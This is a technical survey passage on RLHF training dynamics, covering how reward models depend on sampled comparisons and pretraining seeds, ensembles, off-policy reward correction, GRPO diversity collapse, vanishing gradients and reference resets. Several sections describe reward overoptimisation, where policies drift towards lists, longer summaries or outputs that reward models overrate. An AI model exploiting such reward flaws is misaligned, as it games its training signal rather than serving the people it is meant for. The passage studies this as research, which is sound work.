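| Nearly all A | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Unchanged |
| Nearly all B | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | Divided by 81 |
| Nearly all C | −2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | Unchanged |
| Equal shares | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | Divided by 3.2 |

A fixed reward multiplies the ratio of C to A by the same factor, exp((r(C) − r(A))/β), for every starting policy, so it could not leave the ratio unchanged for one and divide it by 81 for another. The two policies share a written objective and a population of judges, but they effectively train on different rewards. When nearly all the samples are C, B gets the highest reward, although judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten.

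In the circular example, the fit gives the top score to whichever response beats the most common one in the sample. Munos and colleagues prove that some dependence on the sample is unavoidable whenever the best Bradley-Terry fit gets a pair wrong. In that case, another policy that can produce the same responses will yield different score differences. They construct this policy by making one response in the pair more common and every other response half as common. The size of the change depends on how badly the preferences violate the model, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the change matters in practice.

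When preferences are all fairly close to even, the compromise has a simple form. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fitted scores then come from weighted least squares. They minimise

Σ ρ(y, z) [ ℓ(y, z) − ( r(y) − r(z) ) ]²

where ℓ(y, z) is the log-odds that people choose y over z and ρ(y, z) is the share of comparisons involving that pair. Suppose the log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0 for A over C. If people never compare A with C directly, the fit puts A 0.4 above C. If all three pairs are equally common, the gap is 0.13.

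Sampling the pairs equally would remove the dependence on one policy's habits, but the reward model's compromise could still rank the responses wrongly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three equally common pairs in which the fitted reward model ranks B above A, even though A is the best response on full deliberation.

### Modelling the pair instead of the response

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose. This model can learn the 90%, 90% and 50% in the example above without compromising between pairs, so with unlimited data and a perfect representation, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appeared. It receives the competing response as an input, whereas a reward model implicitly compares each response with the mix of responses it was trained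 on.

The claim is only that a preference model depends "essentially" less on the data than a reward model does. With limited data or an approximate model, a preference model's accuracy on a given pair still depends on how many training comparisons are near that pair. A preference model trained almost entirely on comparisons with A may be uncertain or inaccurate when comparing B with C, whereas the reward model in the example is confidently wrong even with unlimited data.

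A preference model doesn't give each response a score, so the training objective has to change too. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that people prefer. The target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the A, B, C example, always answering A is an equilibrium. So is any mixture of A and C in which A has at least half the probability, because B cannot beat it. Adding a KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but also makes it depend on the reference policy. The method therefore removes one source of dependence on the training history, but the reference policy remains another.

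Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly to changes in the population of judges. They describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives one response. If that type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to another response. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time in both cases. Their reward-maximising policy has no KL penalty, however, so the contrast is sharper than it would be in ordinary RLHF. With a penalty, the policy stays near its reference when rewards are nearly equal, and the jump disappears.

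The worst-case theory favours preference models more strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. They measure distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility. For Nash learning, the worst-case distortion is about half of a parameter that measures how sharply users' choices follow their utilities, and it doesn't depend on how developers sample the pairs. For RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint, it is at least about twice as large. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially in that parameter or without limit, depending on how the pairs are sampled. These bounds are for the least favourable populations, so they don't predict how much an ordinary developer would gain.

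The experimental evidence is weaker. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. Their best variant of Nash learning beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, while a simpler variant, in which the policy competes against itself, beat it 48.9% of the time. They warn that this doesn't establish that either approach is better, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The experiment also compared finished policies, so it didn't directly test the claim about sampling. A direct test would fit both kinds of model to comparisons from several different policies and measure how much each changes.

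### The same comparisons, different reward models

A reward model depends on the pretrained weights it starts from, even when the comparisons are held fixed. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

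The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. The largest ones predicted human choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On choices between assistant replies, from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer looking only at validation accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

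Optimisation exposed the differences. Eisenstein and colleagues generated 64 summaries of each post and asked how often two reward models would pick the same one as the best:

| Size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best summary roughly three times out of four, and larger models agreed no more often. This is still far more agreement than the 1.6% expected by chance.

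Some of these disagreements could be harmless, since the top few summaries out of 64 may be almost equally good. The scores give a better idea of how much the disagreements matter. With the largest reward models, picking the best of 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that did the picking. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models with different seeds at 2.35. About three quarters of the apparent gain therefore remained when models with different pretraining seeds did the scoring, and the rest was specific to the reward model that picked the summaries or to its pretraining.

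Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. They sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 steps, and the rank correlation between pairs of reward models fell over training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and when the models had different pretraining seeds. They call this problem underspecification. Many reward models fit the preference data equally well, and the policy moves toward outputs on which those models differ. This also casts doubt on the common practice of training on one reward model and evaluating with another. Bai and colleagues had done this with two reward models fitted to separate halves of their data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models came from the same pretraining, so the check may have understated the problem.

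Later work finds the same pattern with other data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from a shared foundation on one open preference dataset and compared their scores on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The variance between the ten scores for a given response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every category. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of two points, and in the Bradley-Terry model a response that scores two points higher than another is preferred 88% of the time. The paper rules out harmless offsets, where each model adds its own constant to every score, as the full explanation for the variance.

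The choice of base model affects a reward model in a more recognisable way than the random seed does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to a prompt, then analysed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with word lists from psycholinguistics. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, differed systematically in the values they favoured. The base models' own token probabilities showed the same differences before any preference training. Because publicly available reward models also differ in their training data, the researchers trained new ones while controlling the source and quantity of the comparisons, and the biases persisted. Two teams with identical human judgements could therefore train reward models with different biases because they picked different base models.

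### What ensembles fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from five reward models with the same pretraining seed and others from five with different pretraining seeds. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which they had to fix first so that a median or minimum across models would be meaningful.

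A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data judged the outputs. On summarisation, with the 3-billion-parameter models, the sample that a single reward model ranked best of 64 beat the SFT model's summary 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for the ensemble with a shared pretraining seed and 90.0% for the one with different seeds. For assistant replies, with 32 samples, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

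Ensembles mattered more in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. The effect was clearest for the smallest reward models on assistant replies. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025, the judge's average score for policies trained on a single reward model fell from 1.43 to −0.35, a clear sign of overoptimisation. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 when the members had different pretraining seeds. These results probably make all three methods look better than they are, because the judge was trained on the same data as the reward models and may share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimisation.

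Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that all of them make. Only about 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, and people chose lists no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's replies were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its members. On a second task, summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

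Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members extrapolate in the same direction. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of response is good. The seed helps determine which unusual summaries score best, which makes that part of the final model's behaviour harder to predict. But the drift towards lists and longer summaries seems to come from something the reward models have in common, so a developer might foresee it from a few trial runs.

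### How one training run outgrows its reward model

The reward model stays fixed during a run, while the policy changes with every update. The policy's answers can therefore drift away from those the reward model was trained on, even without a second round of data collection. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as a result of this shift.

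Ackermann and colleagues compare the reward model that best predicts people's choices between responses from the SFT checkpoint with the one that best predicts choices between responses from the current policy. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, the same scores would best predict both sets of choices. They assume that it can't, in which case the two fits generally coincide only at the first update. After that, training uses the wrong reward and follows the wrong gradient, even with unlimited comparisons from the SFT checkpoint and unlimited reinforcement learning, so it may converge to a suboptimal policy.

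The obvious remedy is to ask people for new comparisons, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to produce. If π_1 is the SFT checkpoint and π_i the current policy, a recorded pair gets the weight

w = [ π_i(y⁺) π_i(y⁻) ] / [ π_1(y⁺) π_1(y⁻) ]

and the reward model minimises the weighted loss. Both probabilities are available from the models themselves, so the method needs no new responses or labels.

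In the A, B, C example, suppose the SFT checkpoint gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, and the policy now gives B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. Each comparison of B with C then gets a weight of 98, each of A with B a weight of 1, and each of A with C a weight of about 0.01. On average, the weighted data have the same proportions as data from the new policy, and the fit moves from the first row of the earlier table towards the second.

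However, the correction may rest on very few human choices. Out of 10,000 random pairs from that SFT checkpoint, only about two would compare B with C, and each would count 98 times. If either judge made an unusual choice, the reward model would learn it as if it were common. If the SFT checkpoint never produced a C, there would be no comparisons with C to reweight.

The theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. If no weight exceeds W and the loss on a single pair never exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

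4W·R_N + W·C·√( (2/N) · log(2/δ) )

N is the number of comparisons, and R_N measures how easily this class of reward models could fit random labels. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows, but only if the weights are used. If W doubles, developers need four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a better reward model doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimal policy.

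The weights become unmanageable for long responses. If the policy makes every token of a 106-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 176 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 31,000 into 1.01. Even a pair that had become 10^43 times less likely would still get a weight of about 0.9. They also refit the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, because refitting it after each update would take too much computation.

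The first test of the method was a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model small enough that its full weights could be used. Measured by the true reward, ordinary PPO improved and then got worse, while two refits brought the policy close to the optimum. This supports the theory fairly directly.

In the language-model experiments, a strong eight-billion-parameter reward model, called a gold reward model, stood in for human judges, both labelling the training pairs and judging the results. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation, PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and two refits raised this to 73.6% (averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points). With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on general assistant prompts were only about three points. With GPT-4.1 nano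 as both labeller and judge in place of the gold reward model, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from correcting the reward, because at each refit Ackermann and colleagues also reset the reference policy to the current one and restarted the value model and optimiser. In separate single-seed runs, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Resetting the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points cover all the other changes, including the reward correction, and repeated runs of this setup differ by two or three points. Resetting the reference loosens the KL penalty, as the exact solution shows, but weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

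Because the weights are so heavily flattened, the refit is close to training a second reward model on the same data. The disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues found suggest that a second model would not share all of the first one's errors, so switching models midway might help even without the weighting. The ablations don't include a refit with exactly equal weights, which would separate the effect of switching from the effect of the weighting.

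Refitting the reward model increased training time only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes, because generating responses for PPO takes far longer than refitting.

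## How policy optimisation decides where training ends

Even a fixed, error-free reward doesn't determine which policy a training run produces. The optimiser changes the policy in small steps, learns only from responses the current policy generates, and runs until the engineers stop it. A model with three possible responses is enough to show the effect.

### Why equally good responses gain unequally

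Give each response i its own adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models use to choose each token:

π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j)

The mean reward is J = Σ π_j r_j. A small increase in θ_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Adding up the effects on the mean reward gives

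∂J/∂θ_i = π_i (r_i − J)

With very small steps and no KL penalty, each logit therefore moves at the rate π_i(r_i − J). This small-step limit is called gradient flow. The factor π_i appears because the policy is trained on its own samples, so a response it rarely produces contributes little to the average update.

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by algebra with probability 0.2 and by geometry with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward J is 0.3. Under gradient flow, the logit for algebra starts rising at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 and the logit for geometry at 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, so the ratio of the two probabilities immediately rises above 2:1. The exact solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so it keeps the ratio at 2:1 for every β above zero.

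Dividing the algebra logit's rate of change by the geometry logit's gives exp(θ_algebra − θ_geometry), so exp(−θ_geometry) − exp(−θ_algebra) stays constant during training. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this difference is 10 − 5 = 5. As θ_algebra grows without limit, exp(−θ_algebra) shrinks to zero, so exp(−θ_geometry) can't fall below 5. The geometry logit therefore levels off while the algebra logit keeps rising, and algebra's probability approaches 1.

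| Mean reward | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong | Algebra : geometry | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.065 | 0.01 | 14 | 62 |
| 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 43 | about 530 |

Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Geometry gains at first, peaks at about 0.17 when the mean reward is near 0.75, and then declines. An engineer who stops at a mean reward of 0.90 gets a 5:1 ratio of algebra to geometry, and one who waits for 0.99 gets 14:1. The exact solution with β = 0.33 gives algebra 0.60 and geometry 0.30, but its mean reward is also 0.90, so an engineer can't use the reward curve to distinguish it from the policy stopped at 0.90.

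A small KL penalty eventually restores the 2:1 ratio, but a real run may end first. The penalty's gradient on a logit is also multiplied by π_i, so it is weak for responses that have become rare. If β is 0.01 and the policy has reached the last row of the table, the ratio would take more than a thousand further units of time to fall from 43:1 to 4:1, whereas the model took only ten units to reach 90% accuracy.

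Letting training run forever and then shrinking β towards zero therefore gives 2:1, while setting β to zero from the start gives total collapse. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for a model that chooses a reasoning strategy before writing an answer. If the penalty shrinks towards zero but stays positive, the policy keeps the starting model's preferences among the strategies that survive, whereas with no penalty it collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

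### How sampling picks a winner

Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, samples K responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, replaces r_i − J. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, all right answers in a group get the same advantage, A⁺.

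Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate what this does to two right answers with probabilities π_1 and π_2. If α is the learning rate, the expected change in log(π_1/π_2) at each update is

α · A⁺ · K · (π_1 − π_2)

The more likely answer gains probability relative to the other, and the wider the gap, the more strongly the next update favours it. The equation has the same form as the gradient flow above, with A⁺ in place of 1 − J. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a toy policy with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability during training.

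If the two answers start out equally likely, the expected change is zero and exact gradient flow would keep them equal. Sampling breaks the tie, because eight right answers drawn from two equally likely methods split four to four only 27% of the time. The update favours whichever method came up more often, and later batches then tend to contain more of it. In the toy policy, GRPO collapsed onto one method arbitrarily. Two runs with the same starting weights, reward and settings could therefore favour different methods only because their random seeds differ.

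Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible once an answer's probability falls well below 1/K, because few sampled groups then contain it. But in a real model, training on other prompts changes the same weights, which might make the answer common again.

In GRPO, rewards stop changing the model when every answer in a group is right, because every reward then equals the group's average. An algorithm that doesn't subtract an average can keep changing the model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They prove that without a KL penalty, each update has the same loss as SFT on the valid paths the model has just produced. The model's paths kept getting less varied even after training accuracy reached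 100%.

Chance is a plausible cause of the lost variety. Each batch contains some valid paths more often than their probabilities predict, the update makes those paths more likely, and nothing reverses the increase. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. The exact solution has the same trade-off, because any β above zero leaves wrong answers with some probability.

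Sampling can narrow the policy even if the optimisation is exact. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a setting where an answer earns a reward only if it appeared in a sample from the starting model and a verifier accepted it. In the example above, eight samples would miss algebra 17% of the time and geometry 43% of the time. If they missed only geometry, the exact solution with β = 0.33 would give algebra a probability of 0.84, geometry 0.02 and the wrong answer 0.14.

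Gai and colleagues also prove that if the samples include every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They count this as another cause of diversity collapse. But proportional gains don't change the ratios between correct answers, so they can't explain why one correct method displaces another.

### Narrowing in language models

Cheng and colleagues looked for these changes in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Before and after training, they sampled 16 of the model's responses to each of 240 questions, then used a language model to help group the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease.

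On one coding question, the original model's 16 responses used three methods, and after training all 16 used the same one of those three. Some questions still drew more than one method after training, since the average was 2.66 methods per question.

About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Training didn't necessarily create these methods, since 16 samples would miss a method with a 5% probability 44% of the time. Still, the result complicates the idea that training always favours the method that was most likely at the start. On another coding question, all 16 of the original model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. The idea applies to methods that earn equal rewards on a training prompt, but these methods may have earned different rewards,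 and these questions may not have been training prompts.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the model selects a strategy using a linear function of fixed features of the prompt. A strategy that becomes more likely on a training prompt then also becomes more likely on a new prompt, by an amount that depends on how much the two prompts' features overlap. This can help or hurt, because the strategy may be useless for the new problem. Training on the same mathematics problems changed the performance of the Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

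Narrowing also affects what a model can solve with many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues most often saw Pass@1 rise and Pass@1024 fall. On BoxNet, a task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Training apparently made rare successful strategies more common there, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

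Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing the algorithm. Their version of GRPO shifts the training signal from overused right answers to underused ones without changing the total signal. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised Pass@64 by up to ten percentage points, while Pass@1 stayed competitive. The verifier's definition of a right answer was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the algorithm divided probability among right answers.

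### Where the gradient almost disappears

A policy can also stop improving long before it is good. If all the responses it is likely to write have nearly the same reward, r_i − J is close to zero for each of them. Better responses may exist, but they contribute little to the gradient because their probability π_i is small.

A prompt might have one good response, with reward 1, and one bad response, with reward 0. If the good response starts with probability 0.3, gradient flow raises that probability to 0.5 in 1.8 units of time. If it starts at 0.0001, reaching 0.5 takes about 5,000 units, and the response is still rare for nearly all of that time.

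Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result for models that write one token at a time. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ · SD(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward, L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how much the logits can change when the weights change. SD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. Cutting that deviation by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound on the gradient by a factor of 100, whatever the average reward. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large deviation doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

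PPO has the same problem, because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy stays close to the one that generated the batch. A higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

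Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts where the rewards were low and barely varied, and reinforcement learning improved the responses to those prompts very little. They also ran controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause, and progress was still extremely slow.

A short round of SFT helped because it gave the model some better responses to learn from. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. A small difference in the starting checkpoint can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning makes progress on a prompt.

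### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, but the gradient also depends on how far apart their scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

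Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, because the model can rank every response correctly while giving almost the same score to all those the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still produce fast progress if it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. These are extreme cases, and the second reward model would be a poor choice for almost any other purpose.

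To test this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models on its comparisons of responses, varying how many of those responses came from the policy's starting checkpoint. They also moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of the rewards, all normalised to a common scale.

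| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation between variance and improvement in the true reward was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Both correlations were calculated from only a handful of rewards, one of which the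 researchers built specifically to have low variance.

Squeezing the scores would have made no difference to best-of-n, which uses only their ranking. In RLHF with a fixed β, squeezing also moves the exact solution closer to the reference policy, so it can reduce improvement even when optimisation isn't slow.

As the last section described, the choice of training responses affects what a reward model favours. The table shows that it also affects how quickly a particular policy can learn from the reward model, since training on comparisons of the policy's own responses produced a reward model that separated those responses more widely.

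The best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one excellent response gives almost no gradient to a policy that almost never writes that response, though it might suit another policy very well. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several starting policies, different reward models produced the largest true improvement for different policies. One inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

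Engineers usually stop training after a few epochs, when the policy from a slow run can still be far from that of a fast one, though in principle the slow run might eventually reach the same policy. Longer training can also reverse the ranking of reward models, because the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

### How the best response can disappear while reward rises

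The prompts above are hard because good responses start out rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can also get stuck when the starting model often gives the best response. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so a higher number means worse coverage. This number can become enormous during training even as the mean reward rises at every step.

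Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, and a slightly worse one has reward 0.95 and probability 0.6. The remaining 0.2 is spread over many thousands of bad responses with reward 0. The mean reward is initially 0.77. Under the gradient flow, the logit of the best response initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046, and that of the slightly worse one at 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108. Each bad response is so rare that its logit barely moves.

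Both of the better responses gain probability from the bad ones, but the second-best grows so much faster that it soon gains probability from the best one too. By the time the mean reward is almost 0.95, the best response's probability has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.001. Halving the reward gap, to 0.025, lowers it to about seven in a billion. The best response eventually recovers because its reward is above average, but it recovers extremely slowly because it is so rare. With a gap of 0.05, the mean reward passes 0.90 after about 24 units of time, and the best response is still becoming rarer 10,000 units later.

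Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. For any target error ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. At some point during training, the probability of the best response falls to exp(−c/√ε), where c stays between fixed positive limits. If C is one divided by that probability, the number of steps before the mean reward stays within ε of the maximum is at least of order

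C / (α√ε)

The learning rate α can be anything up to 0.2. Reducing the error ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes 1/√ε ten times larger, which multiplies the exponent by about ten. On the same problem, best-of-n would find a best response 99% of the time with 26 samples.

In the proof, every response has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses can explain the collapse. The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are common. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist in more complicated settings, but their proof doesn't extend to those settings.

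The lower bound holds with a KL penalty of any strength. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the starting model to get within ε of the maximum, so the penalty coefficient β has to be small, of order ε. With a penalty that weak, the best response can become very rare before the penalty significantly counteracts the decline. By then, the penalty's gradient on that response is also tiny, because it is multiplied by π_i.

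### What resetting the reference repairs

Resetting the reference policy each round allows a strong penalty without keeping the policy near its starting point, because the penalty applies only to how far the policy moves within that round.

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.95, an exact round with β = 1 raises the probability of the best response from 0.20 to 0.24. Each further round multiplies its odds against the slightly worse response by exp(0.05). The two are equally likely after 22 rounds, and the best response reaches about 0.87 after 60. Its probability never falls along the way. One exact round with β = 1/60 would give the same policy as the 60 rounds. Exact optimisation can therefore reach the same policies without resets, but resets replace one problem that gradient steps handle badly with a series of easier ones.

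Huang and colleagues work out how accurately training must solve each round. If C_0 is the starting model's coverage and there are T rounds, the new policy's KL divergence from the round's exact solution must be no more than

1 / (64 · C_0 · T² · log(eT))

The final policy's mean reward is then within β log(2C_0)/T of the maximum. For most prompts, the policy also remains, throughout training, at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response. The share of prompts this covers depends on the number of rounds and is at least 79% with 100 rounds.

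Those accuracy requirements are strict. With C_0 = 6 and β = 1, ten rounds guarantee a mean reward within 0.25 of the maximum only if each round ends within 0.000008 nats of its exact solution. Practical recipes often take only one to four gradient steps on a batch. A run that doesn't meet the condition may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ rather than exponentially. The proof assumes a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. They also compared the methods on a modified version of their difficult problem, using exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps. Ordinary REINFORCE stayed on a reward plateau for a long time, while the version with resets kept improving its coverage and finished sooner.

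Some large training recipes already use resets, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's ProRL. In the single-seed ablation by Ackermann and colleagues, a reset alone brought most of the improvement. This also fits the theory, though the reset loosened the overall penalty too. The theory assumes that the reward is right. If the reward model overrates a response, resets can help the policy reach that response too.

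### Settings that change the result

Under PPO's clipping rule, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability exceeds a limit, commonly 1.2 times its probability when the batch was generated. Each new batch resets the limit. On the first gradient step the probability has not yet changed, so clipping matters only when training takes several steps on the same batch.

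Huang and colleagues find that clipping reduces the number of samples needed by preventing a few very large probability ratios from dominating the estimate. Clipping doesn't by itself keep good responses common, and whether it can do so without a KL penalty is an open question. Their guarantee requires clipping limits wide enough to leave each round's exact solution unclipped. An upper limit of 1.2 would require β to be about 11 times the maximum reward, so weakening the penalty may also require wider clipping limits.

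Where the KL penalty enters the code also matters. Subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from each response's reward gives the right gradient, but averaging the same log-ratio over the policy's current samples and adding it to the loss does not. The derivative of that term is an average of ∇ log π(y), whose expected value is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. A penalty would still appear in the logs, but on average the policy would train as if β were zero.

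Another option is to add the average of π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 to the loss. Its value is also an unbiased estimate of the usual KL divergence, but on fresh samples its expected gradient is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the algebra and geometry example, the optimum keeps the 2:1 ratio under both penalties, but with β = 0.33 its mean reward is 0.79 under this penalty and 0.90 under the usual one.

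The effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation depends on where the KL penalty is applied. On a prompt where 99% of answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division makes the reward signal about ten times larger. If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing, the penalty grows by about the same factor. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, it stays the same size and is about ten times weaker relative to the reward on that prompt. For a single prompt without a penalty, the division changes only how fast the policy moves along its path. When many prompts share weights, it changes how much each prompt influences the path.

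Some algorithms replace the policy gradient with a regression. The method used for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model fits log(π/π_t) to each reward minus the average reward, where π_t is the current policy. In the algebra and geometry example with β = 1, an exact fit would give probabilities that add up to 1.12, so the policy can only fit the targets approximately. Huang and colleagues show that this approximate fit is biased towards π_t, and that even a perfect minimiser can miss the exact solution for that round. They propose a stronger penalty, which keeps the error small but requires more rounds.

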